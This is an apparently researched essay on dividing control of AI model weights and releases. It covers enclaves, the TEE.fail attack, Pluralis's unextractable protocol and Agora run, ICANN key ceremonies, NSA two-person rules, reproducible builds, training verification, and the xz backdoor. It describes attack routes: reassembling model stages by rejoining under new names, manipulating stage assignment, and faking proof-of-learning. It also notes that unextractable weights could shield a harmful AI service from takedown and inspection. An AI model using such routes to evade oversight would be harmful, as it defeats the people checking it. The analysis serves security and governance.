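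With an enclave, the full model does exist in one place, and its secrecy depends on the chip. In October 2025, researchers, including some at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. They could also fake the proof that a program was running under Nvidia's protection. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the compute firm in a divided project would have.

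| Method | What a party or machine can read | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model splitting | Its own layers | Mostly network traffic | Someone may retrain the missing layers |
| Multiparty computation | Random-looking shares | Very high | Parties may collude |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted numbers | Very high | Key holders may collude |
| Secure enclave | Only what leaves the enclave | A few per cent in use | Flaws in the chip, or physical attacks |

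### Pieces that stop fitting together

Model splitting has another weakness when anyone may join. A large model can run as a series of stages, each a block of consecutive layers on a different machine. Each stage has several copies for speed and safety. A participant might copy one stage, leave, rejoin under another name and copy the next, repeating this until it has the whole model.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2025) proposes a way to prevent this by making copies from different times incompatible. The researchers, who work at Pluralis, want contributors to earn money by selling access to the model, and nobody would pay for access if any contributor could take a copy.

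Let V be the table of weights at the end of one stage, and U the table at the start of the next. At regular intervals, the first stage generates a random table T that has an inverse, T⁻¹, meaning that multiplying by one and then the other changes nothing. The first stage replaces V with VT, and the second replaces U with T⁻¹U. This changes the signal passing between the stages, but T and T⁻¹ cancel, so the model gives the same answers. Both stages then discard T.

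Ordinary numbers can stand in for the tables. Suppose V is 6 and U is 2, so together they multiply a signal by 12.

| Time | T | V | U | V × U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| After the first change | 3 | 18 | 2/3 | 12 |
| After the second change | 1/2 | 9 | 4/3 | 12 |

An attacker who copied V at the start and U after the second change would get 6 × 4/3 = 8, which is wrong. To correct this, the attacker would need to multiply by 1.5, the product of both values of T, but has seen only the second value. In a model whose signals have 2,048 numbers per token, each T contains about 4.2 million numbers, so guessing the first T is not feasible.

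Someone who copies neighbouring stages one change apart knows the T that connects them. The protocol therefore makes newcomers wait for two changes before they start work. It also relies on honest participants to discard each T, since nobody can check whether a participant has kept a record of it.

Long and colleagues estimate an attacker's chance of collecting a complete set. Let p be the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each stage and S the number of stages. T now stands for the number of time steps, each beginning with a change. Without the protection, the attacker can collect the stages at any time, and the chance is roughly (pRT)^S. With it, the attacker must get every stage within three consecutive steps, and the chance is roughly (T − 2)(3pR)^S.

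If p is 0.01, R is 10, S is 8 and T is 5, these formulas give about 0.4% without protection and 0.02% with it. These approximations overstate the danger here, and the full formulas give 0.06% and 0.006%. But five steps would last only two and a half minutes if the stages changed every 30 seconds, as in one of the team's tests, so the next table applies the full formulas to longer periods.

| Time steps | Duration at 30 seconds each | Chance without protection | Chance with protection |
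|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 minutes | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 8.3 hours | Nearly 100% | 2% |
| 115,200 | 40 days | Nearly 100% | 91% |

With these numbers, the protection would probably fail over a 40-day run. But the formulas assume that the attacker gets new random places at every step, and Long and colleagues propose rules to prevent that. Each machine keeps its stage, and the machines that have waited longest get the next free places. These rules should make the real risk much lower. Using 20 stages instead of eight would also reduce the 40-day risk, to about one in four million under the same formula.

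The protection itself adds little overhead. In a Llama model with about a billion weights, a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time and 10% to GPU memory. Even after 10,000 changes, the model's performance was almost unaffected, provided the machines kept a high-precision copy of the weights to limit rounding errors. In training runs with small GPT-2 models, the method added 1.6% to training time and produced almost the same final results as ordinary training.

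An attacker with a full set of mismatched pieces could try to repair them with further training. To test this, the team applied different transformations to every layer of a one-billion-weight Llama model, which made it about as bad at predicting text as an untrained model. Restoring it to a modest standard took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and a stricter standard took about 80%.

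Like the DeepMind figures, these figures depend on which attacks the team tried. The team reports retraining all the mismatched weights together. An attacker might instead freeze those weights and search only for the missing product of the Ts at each boundary, which could take much less work. The test also put a mismatch between every pair of layers. A model with several layers in each stage would have fewer mismatches to repair, so the figure might be well below 60%.

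A quicker attack is possible if the same input passes through the model at both times, because the attacker can then compare the activations and calculate the missing product directly. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because random inputs rarely repeat, and they expect checks on each machine's output to catch anyone who sends false activations to force a match.

They tested the method only by simulating participants on a single machine, without real network conditions or attacks that exploit a machine's timing or memory. They also assume that most participants are honest.

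A more basic difficulty is that the method prevents people from inspecting the weights or disabling the model. Evaluators could still ask the model questions, but they could not examine its internal workings the way Goodfire does at OpenAI. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the method could help someone run a harmful AI service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together. The group would have to decide in advance how to stop the model, because no member could fully inspect it alone.

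### How strangers trained Pluralis-8B

Pluralis tested divided training in public between 14 May and 23 June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its first large run. The run trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on about 500 billion tokens of web text. In total, 330 contributor machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards and ordinary internet connections.

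The model had seven stages. Each worker machine held one copy of one stage, and programs called trainers passed the text and activations from stage to stage without holding any weights.

Sending activations over the internet would normally be far too slow. A passage of 4,096 tokens produces about 671 megabits at each boundary between stages, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second, the minimum connection speed for contributors. Pluralis designed the model so that all its stages shared a compact representation of the activations, and the machines had to send only about a hundredth as much data.

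Copies of the same stage also learned from different passages, so their weights gradually diverged. Every 20 steps, the machines averaged a different 5% of their weights, so every weight was averaged within 400 steps. The machines kept training during the averaging.

Agora coped well with turnover among its machines, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, training recovered without intervention. Agora processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing capacity as a conventional cluster of H100 chips training a similar Llama model, a fairly small reduction for such a mixed collection of machines.

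The model's quality is harder to judge. A conventional reference run reached a slightly lower loss, but Pluralis ran it for only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The reference also used Agora's method of compressing signals, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm that compression did to both models.

The run used about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Meta used over 1,200 times as many for its largest Llama 3 model, so Pluralis-8B doesn't show that volunteers could train a frontier model. Avraham and colleagues give one reason larger models may be easier to divide. If the signal for each token becomes twice as long, the traffic between stages doubles but the calculation inside each stage quadruples. The machines then have more time to send each signal while they work on others. But a larger stage takes longer to download, which makes it harder for newcomers to catch up.

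### Pluralis could assemble the whole model

Avraham and colleagues' statement that "no single party ever possesses the full weights" is true of each contributor's machine, but the allocation of machines shows that it is not true of Pluralis.

| Part of the model | Layers | Pluralis machines | Contributors' machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6 | 8 | None |
| Each of five middle stages | 4 | 4 | About 12 |
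| Last stage | 6 | 16 | None |

Pluralis therefore had at least one copy of every stage throughout the run. It had 44 machines, and contributors provided about 60 at any one time. The first and last stages alone accounted for about 30% of the computing capacity.

Pluralis had two other ways to get the weights. First, contributors regularly sent it their weights for averaging, which only its machines did because an unreliable contributor could have disrupted the process. Second, its machines saved a checkpoint of each stage to cloud storage every 500 steps, and new contributors downloaded their stage from there. Whoever controlled that storage could have joined the seven stage files into a complete model without running any training machines.

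The run apparently didn't use the unextractable method either. Avraham and colleagues mention it as an extension of Agora but don't list it in the configuration for Pluralis-8B. They trained the model with AdamW, a standard procedure for adjusting weights that keeps a running average of squared gradients. Squaring removes the plus and minus signs needed to apply T correctly, so Long and colleagues used a different procedure, Muon.

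The method might also be difficult to combine with Agora's compression, which reduces the 5,120 numbers for each token to about 51. If T acted only on those 51, it would contain about 2,600 numbers instead of millions, so an attacker would have far less to work out.

Contributors could not collect the whole model because Pluralis never let them join the first and last stages. Someone who rejoined often enough might have copied all five middle stages, but would still have lacked 12 of the 32 layers. Pluralis reserved the first and last stages for itself because they needed stable machines with fast connections. A future run that opened them to contributors for the sake of decentralization would lose this protection.

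The paper's title page links to the code and a public dashboard but not to the weights, so it is unclear whether Pluralis has released them, though it was clearly able to.

### One Authorizer and one set of monitors

A service called the Authorizer controlled who could join. It checked each machine's hardware and connection, and could verify that the machine was running unmodified software. It then assigned the machine to a stage that needed more capacity. Admitted machines received a signed credential, which the others could check without contacting the Authorizer. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could remove a participant by refusing to renew its credential.

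Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless because anyone could apply, but Pluralis set the conditions and could change them at any time. It admitted about 60 contributors at a time. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, of which 208 were admitted at least once. Most of the rejected requests arrived when the run was full.

The Authorizer was a sensible defence against unreliable or malicious strangers, but it put control over membership in one place. Anyone who stole its signing key could have created credentials for machines that Pluralis had never approved. A threshold scheme could have required several organizations to sign each credential, though this would have slowed admissions.

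Its way of assigning stages would also weaken the unextractable method, which assumes random assignment. An attacker with several machines might withdraw them all from one stage to create a shortage there, then rejoin under new names in the hope that the Authorizer would send them back to that stage. By creating shortages at different stages, the attacker might gain some influence over which parts of the model it saw.

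Pluralis also monitored the contributors' machines. It couldn't log in to them, so it relied on what they reported and on the shared directory they used to find one another. One service compared the directory with the admission records, checked that each machine was serving its assigned stage and alerted staff to problems. Another collected detailed measurements from every machine. Outsiders could follow the loss and the number of participants on a public dashboard, but they couldn't use it to check whether someone at Pluralis had copied the checkpoints.

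### Who could rebuild Pluralis-8B

The monitoring also gave Pluralis the integrator's know-how. Its staff could see, for example, that the last stage was slowing down all the others. They decided not to add machines there, because more copies would have drifted further apart and harmed the training. That decision required knowledge of both the machines and the learning process, whereas a contributor needed only to install the software and keep a computer running.

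Pluralis had most of the authority too. It chose the model's design and training text and decided who could take part. Contributors could withdraw their machines, but no single contributor could stop the run, because Agora kept spare copies of every stage for reliability. Alice and Bob's design also divides the weights, but each of them has a veto because nobody else holds their layers.

Several organizations could restore that veto if each kept all the copies of its own stages and averaged and stored them itself. If one organization withdrew or lost its data, the others would have to retrain the missing part, so sharing control this way would make the system less reliable.

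Even then, dividing the weights wouldn't stop someone from training another model. Pluralis published its code and a detailed description of its methods, and the training text was already public. At the conventional cluster's efficiency, processing 500 billion tokens would take roughly 21,000 H100-hours, or about $42,000 at $2 an hour. That excludes failed attempts and staff time, but it is cheap enough that an outsider would have little reason to steal the pieces. Dividing the weights offers more protection for a frontier model because training a replacement would cost far more, and the protection is greater still if the training method is secret.

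## Checking the people who release software: key ceremonies, reproducible builds and the xz backdoor

Even if no organization holds all of a model's weights, someone has to approve and release the final version. Software publishers face a similar problem, because whoever releases a program can add something harmful that most users will never notice. The administrators of the internet's address system divide similar authority among many people, and some Linux distributors let outsiders check their work. The maintainer of xz, a small compression program, gave a newcomer the authority to release it, and the newcomer added a backdoor.

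### Two keys for the root zone

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. The root zone is at the top of this system, and is a file that computers use to find .org, .com and the other top-level domains. An attacker who could forge its entries could send people to false websites, so the root zone carries digital signatures. The holder of a private key calculates a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but can't produce another.

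The US company Verisign signs the contents of the root zone with one key. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit, signs Verisign's keys with its own key, called the key signing key. This chain of signatures lets devices verify the data they receive (ICANN, *Inside the Room*). The ICANN unit that runs the key signing key bars anyone who helps control one organization's key from helping to control the other's (IANA, *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator*, 2025).

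ICANN keeps its key at two secure facilities, inside hardware security modules that use the key without revealing it. The modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone tampers with them, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by a volunteer who witnesses their use.

### What happens at a key ceremony

ICANN normally uses the key four times a year, at ceremonies that typically take three to four hours. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) gives most of the steps.

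1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys it wants ICANN to sign, as CircleID (2023) explains.
2. An administrator, who runs the ceremony, enters the safe room with an internal witness, who checks that the administrator follows a written script. Neither may enter alone.
3. One safe controller opens the safe that holds the module. Another opens the safe that holds the volunteers' deposit boxes. Each controller knows only one combination.
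4. At least three volunteers, called crypto officers, open their boxes and take out smart cards. Each box needs both the officer's own key and a key that the administrator holds.
5. The three cards activate the module.
6. The participants confirm that the file came from Verisign. For example, a Verisign representative may read out its hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file.
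7. The module signs the keys, and the administrator exports the signatures. The staff deactivate the module and return everything to the safes in sealed, numbered bags.

Verisign receives signatures for nine slots of about ten days each. Each signature lasts 21 days, so consecutive ones overlap, and Verisign can run the root zone for a quarter without going back to ICANN.

Reaching and activating the module takes seven people. A second witness and a technician bring the minimum for a signing ceremony to nine.

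| Role | Holders | Number needed | How ICANN replaces a holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer | 7 at each facility | 3 to activate the module | Changes the lock on the box and issues new keys |
| Safe controller | 2 for each safe | 1 for each safe | Changes the combination |
| Administrator and internal witness | At least 2 of each | 1 administrator and 2 witnesses | Appoints and trains other staff |
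| Recovery share holder | 7 in total | 5 to restore the key from a backup | Passes the sealed card to a successor, with witnesses |

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras and equipment logs for the ceremony of 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia. It also includes the signing computer's operating system, so outsiders can inspect the software as well as the participants. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smart card, so the security doesn't depend on keeping it secret.

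### How a threshold scheme works

The rule that any three of seven officers can activate the key is a threshold scheme. The recovery shares use a mathematical version, which splits a secret into numbers so that holders learn nothing about it until enough of them combine their shares.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The organizer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret. One point doesn't reveal the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis at any number. Real schemes use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that avoids giving partial clues. A scheme that needs five shares uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

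ICANN can lose two recovery shares and still restore the key from the other five. It also tries to bring at least four officers to each ceremony, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. If each officer had an independent 10% chance of missing a flight, inviting exactly three would give a 73% chance that all three arrived. Inviting four would give a 95% chance that at least three arrived.

The practice statement puts the chance that enough holders would collude at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of them are dishonest. A simple calculation with the same assumption gives a similar result for activating the module. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. If two people are available for each of the four staff positions, the chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 9.75% for each position. The chance of having enough dishonest officers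 and a dishonest person available for every staff position is therefore 0.0038 × 0.0975⁴, or roughly one in three million.

However, employees of ICANN or its affiliate hold the four staff positions. If their employer ordered them to misuse the key, those barriers could all fail together, leaving only the 0.38%. This is a good reason to choose officers from outside ICANN and Verisign. The calculation also leaves out deception. Three honest officers could activate the module without noticing that the administrator was signing the wrong file, so the officers also need to understand what they are approving.

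The participants in ICANN's key ceremony need very little secret knowledge. ICANN publishes the whole procedure, and someone who memorizes it still can't sign anything without the cards and the module. An AI project could use the same method to approve a release. It would do much less to contain the know-how, because what an integrator has learned can't be locked away like a card.

A project also cannot protect a model in quite the way ICANN protects its key. Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that a key can be used to sign or decrypt 100 million times without anyone being able to extract it. He knows of no comparably reliable protection for the weights of a model connected to the internet. Users can also train a smaller model on the original model's answers, which transfers some of its ability without access to the weights.

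### Two administrators at the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a simpler rule after Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator, leaked its documents in 2013. That June, its director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had similar access in parts of the agency's network, according to The Washington Times (2013). Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a report that administrators could access or move key information only with another administrator present. The NSA also locked its server rooms and required two people to enter. Alexander expected the change to take time because the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix.

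The Daily Dot pointed out that two people could conspire to get round the rule, so the number of administrators still matters. If each of 1,000 administrators had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to leak, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was willing and a 26% chance that at least two were. With 100 administrators, the chances would be about 10% and 0.5%. ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reports that the NSA planned a cut of that size, replacing about 90% of its administrators with automation. But whoever controlled the automation would then have some of the access the administrators had lost.

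The second administrator must also be able to follow what the first is doing. Moving a labelled disk is easy to supervise, but a long series of commands may not be. In an AI project, two-person approval would suit a request to copy the weights better than a change to the training program, which the second person would have to study.

### Checking a release by building it again

A compiler turns a program's source code into a file that a computer can run. Most users install that file without compiling it themselves, so they have to trust that the publisher compiled it from the stated source code. A reproducible build removes this need for trust because independent parties can compile the same source with the same tools and compare their files with the published one bit by bit. For the files to match, developers first have to remove harmless differences, such as the compilation time that some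 tools write into the file.

Debian, a major version of Linux, is close to fully reproducible. In June 2026, a test page from Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes the method, listed 36,485 packages as reproducible, or 95.4% of the packages in Debian's next release for ordinary PC processors. Another 1,256, or 3.3%, compiled but gave different results, and most of the rest failed to compile.

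That test compiles each package twice under deliberately different conditions. A second service monitors Debian's official packages and tries to reproduce them (Reproducible Builds, 2026). This comes closer to checking the publisher, though both tests help developers find faults.

In May 2026 Debian's release team made reproducibility a requirement. Its software now blocks new packages that the second service can't reproduce, and existing packages that stop being reproducible. Debian (2026) still allows exceptions, but maintainers have to request and justify them. A Debian package called repro-threshold applies a threshold to installation, so users can rely on a set number of independent rebuilders instead of one.

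Reproducible builds let outsiders check a publisher's work without giving anyone a veto or a secret key, but everyone who rebuilds a program needs its complete source code. This isn't a problem for Debian, because its source is already public. In a secret AI project, every independent rebuilder would also gain the project's know-how. Even when a rebuilt program matches the published one, the source itself may be harmful.

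### Can outsiders check a training run?

An auditor could apply the same idea to a model by training it again from the same text and code. The new model would probably differ from the original even if the developer were honest, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

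A GPU divides a large sum among many units that work at the same time, and different GPUs divide it differently. Even on one machine, the software may use different methods for the same calculation. These variations change each result only slightly, but training feeds every result into the next step, so the differences can grow. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a case in which repeating one training run on different platforms changed the accuracy by 2.9%.

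Repeating a frontier run in full would also be extremely expensive, so researchers have looked at checking parts of it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the developer save checkpoints and record which data it used between them. An auditor then starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The auditor accepts small differences because exact agreement is unlikely. In 2023, Fang and colleagues, who included several of the original researchers, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance to pass the check without doing the claimed training.

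*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) tries to get an exact match instead. Software settings can make a run repeatable on one type of GPU, but not across types such as Nvidia's H100 and V100. In the paper's method, developers calculate with extra precision, round at agreed points and record which way they rounded close cases, so that an auditor with another type of GPU can round the same way. The method reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU, but the largest model tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, thousands of times smaller than Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

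*Hawkeye* (2026) addresses audits on a CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor. An auditor who could imitate a GPU's rounding on a CPU wouldn't need the developer's hardware. CPUs are much slower at this work, though, so the auditor could probably check only small pieces of a large run.

The 54 days of Llama 3 training mentioned earlier used about 21 million GPU-hours, which would cost $42 million at $2 an hour. If Meta had saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, an auditor could have re-run 50 of the intervals between them for about $2.1 million. The 1,000 checkpoints would take up about 4,900 terabytes, assuming 12 bytes for each of the model's 405 billion weights.

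Whether 50 intervals are enough depends on how many the developer changed. If the developer had secretly changed 50 of the 1,000 intervals, a random check of 50 would have a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer had changed only one, the chance would be 5%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a false account of the whole run than a brief, deliberate change. The developer would also have to publish a hash of every checkpoint before learning which intervals the auditor had chosen, so that it couldn't replace suspicious checkpoints afterward.

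The auditor needs the checkpoint, the training code and the text for each interval. An auditor who took copies away would have a complete set of weights and much of the training method. Embedded evaluators could re-run the intervals on the developer's own machines without keeping copies, but they would depend on hardware that the developer controls. Even an exact match with the developer's weights would confirm only that the stated text and code produced them. Someone would still have to judge whether the text and code were safe.

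### How a newcomer took over xz

xz is a free compression program that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful improvements. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how Tan worked as a diligent contributor for over two years, and how the role changed hands.

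| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Tan sends a first, harmless contribution |
| April to June 2022 | Other accounts complain about slow progress and press Collin to add a maintainer |
| November 2022 | Bug reports start going to Tan as well as Collin |
| March 2023 | Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| February and March 2024 | Tan publishes two releases containing a backdoor |
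| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund, an outside engineer, makes the discovery public |

The accounts that pressured Collin were probably fake. In June 2022 he replied that his health limited what he could do and that he valued Tan's help, according to *XZ Backdoor*. The handover was sensible from his point of view, because he was overworked and a capable person had already done months of good work.

Few others knew the program well enough to question Tan's changes. According to a blog hosted by the University of Calgary, Collin and Tan made all but 110 of the project's 2,657 contributions. Tan made the releases and also gained control over part of the checking. In 2023 Tan redirected reports from a Google service that automatically tests free software, and changed the project's settings there.

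Freund had no role in the project. He was testing a database when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to xz. The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent. Techyes' *Xz utils linux backdoor attempt* reports that Freund considered the possibility that someone had broken into Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Tan had discussed supposed fixes on several mailing lists for weeks.

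By then the backdoor had been available for about five weeks. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most organizations use. The delay before new software reaches stable versions had given outsiders time to notice it. Relying on this delay would be risky, because a backdoor that didn't slow down logins might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Reproducible builds alone wouldn't have caught Tan, because distributors who compiled the same release would have got the same harmful program. But the release archives contained material missing from the project's public source repository, and LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* asks why projects publish such archives and why distributors build from them. If distributors had required each archive to match the repository, Tan would have had to add the missing material to the repository, where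 others could see it. Some of the hidden code was already there, though, and nobody had noticed it.

### What a safe handover needs

Collin's experience shows how a handover can give an attacker an opportunity, though he hadn't planned to rotate the role on a schedule. Suppose each new integrator has an independent 2% chance of being malicious. A project that appoints four in succession then has a 7.8% chance of appointing at least one malicious integrator. Vetting would have to cut the risk for each appointee to about 0.5% to bring the total back to 2%. Rotation also limits how long a malicious integrator stays in charge, but Tan distributed the xz backdoor in just two releases.

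Vetting has to establish more than competence. Collin could judge Tan's code but had no way to know who Tan was. ICANN invites applications from known members of the technical community, takes references and repeats background checks at least every five years. Its reserve pool had 12 people in 2026, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. Someone like Klaus Fuchs might still have passed a background check, so a new integrator would also need to start with limited authority.

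Overlap gives the outgoing holder time to check the newcomer's work and take the role back if something goes wrong. xz had more than a year of overlap, but this gave little protection because either maintainer could publish a release alone. Requiring both maintainers to approve each release might have helped, if Collin had the energy to examine what he was signing. He kept enough control to recover the project after Freund's discovery, and published clean versions in May 2024.

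ICANN allows much more time when it replaces the root key itself. According to slides from DNS-OARC, it published the new key in January 2025 and planned to start signing with it in October 2026, then revoke the old one in January 2027. At the November 2026 ceremony, it prepared signatures that would let it delay or reverse the change.

The outgoing holder's access then has to end. ICANN changes locks and combinations when people leave, and must destroy an old root key at the first ceremony after a 30-day retention period. An AI project could easily cancel passwords and signing keys, but that wouldn't take back copied weights or know-how. This is why having successive integrators raised the risk of a breach in the earlier calculation.

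Rotation also requires enough qualified people who want the job. Although IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020) calls for limited terms, four of the 21 outside volunteers in 2026 had served since 2010. Their job takes little time. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks officers to make only one or two trips a year, and share holders even fewer. Maintaining xz, by contrast, took constant skilled work, and when Collin needed help, Tan was the only serious candidate. An AI project might also find very few people able to integrate a frontier model, and would then be under similar pressure to accept whoever was available.
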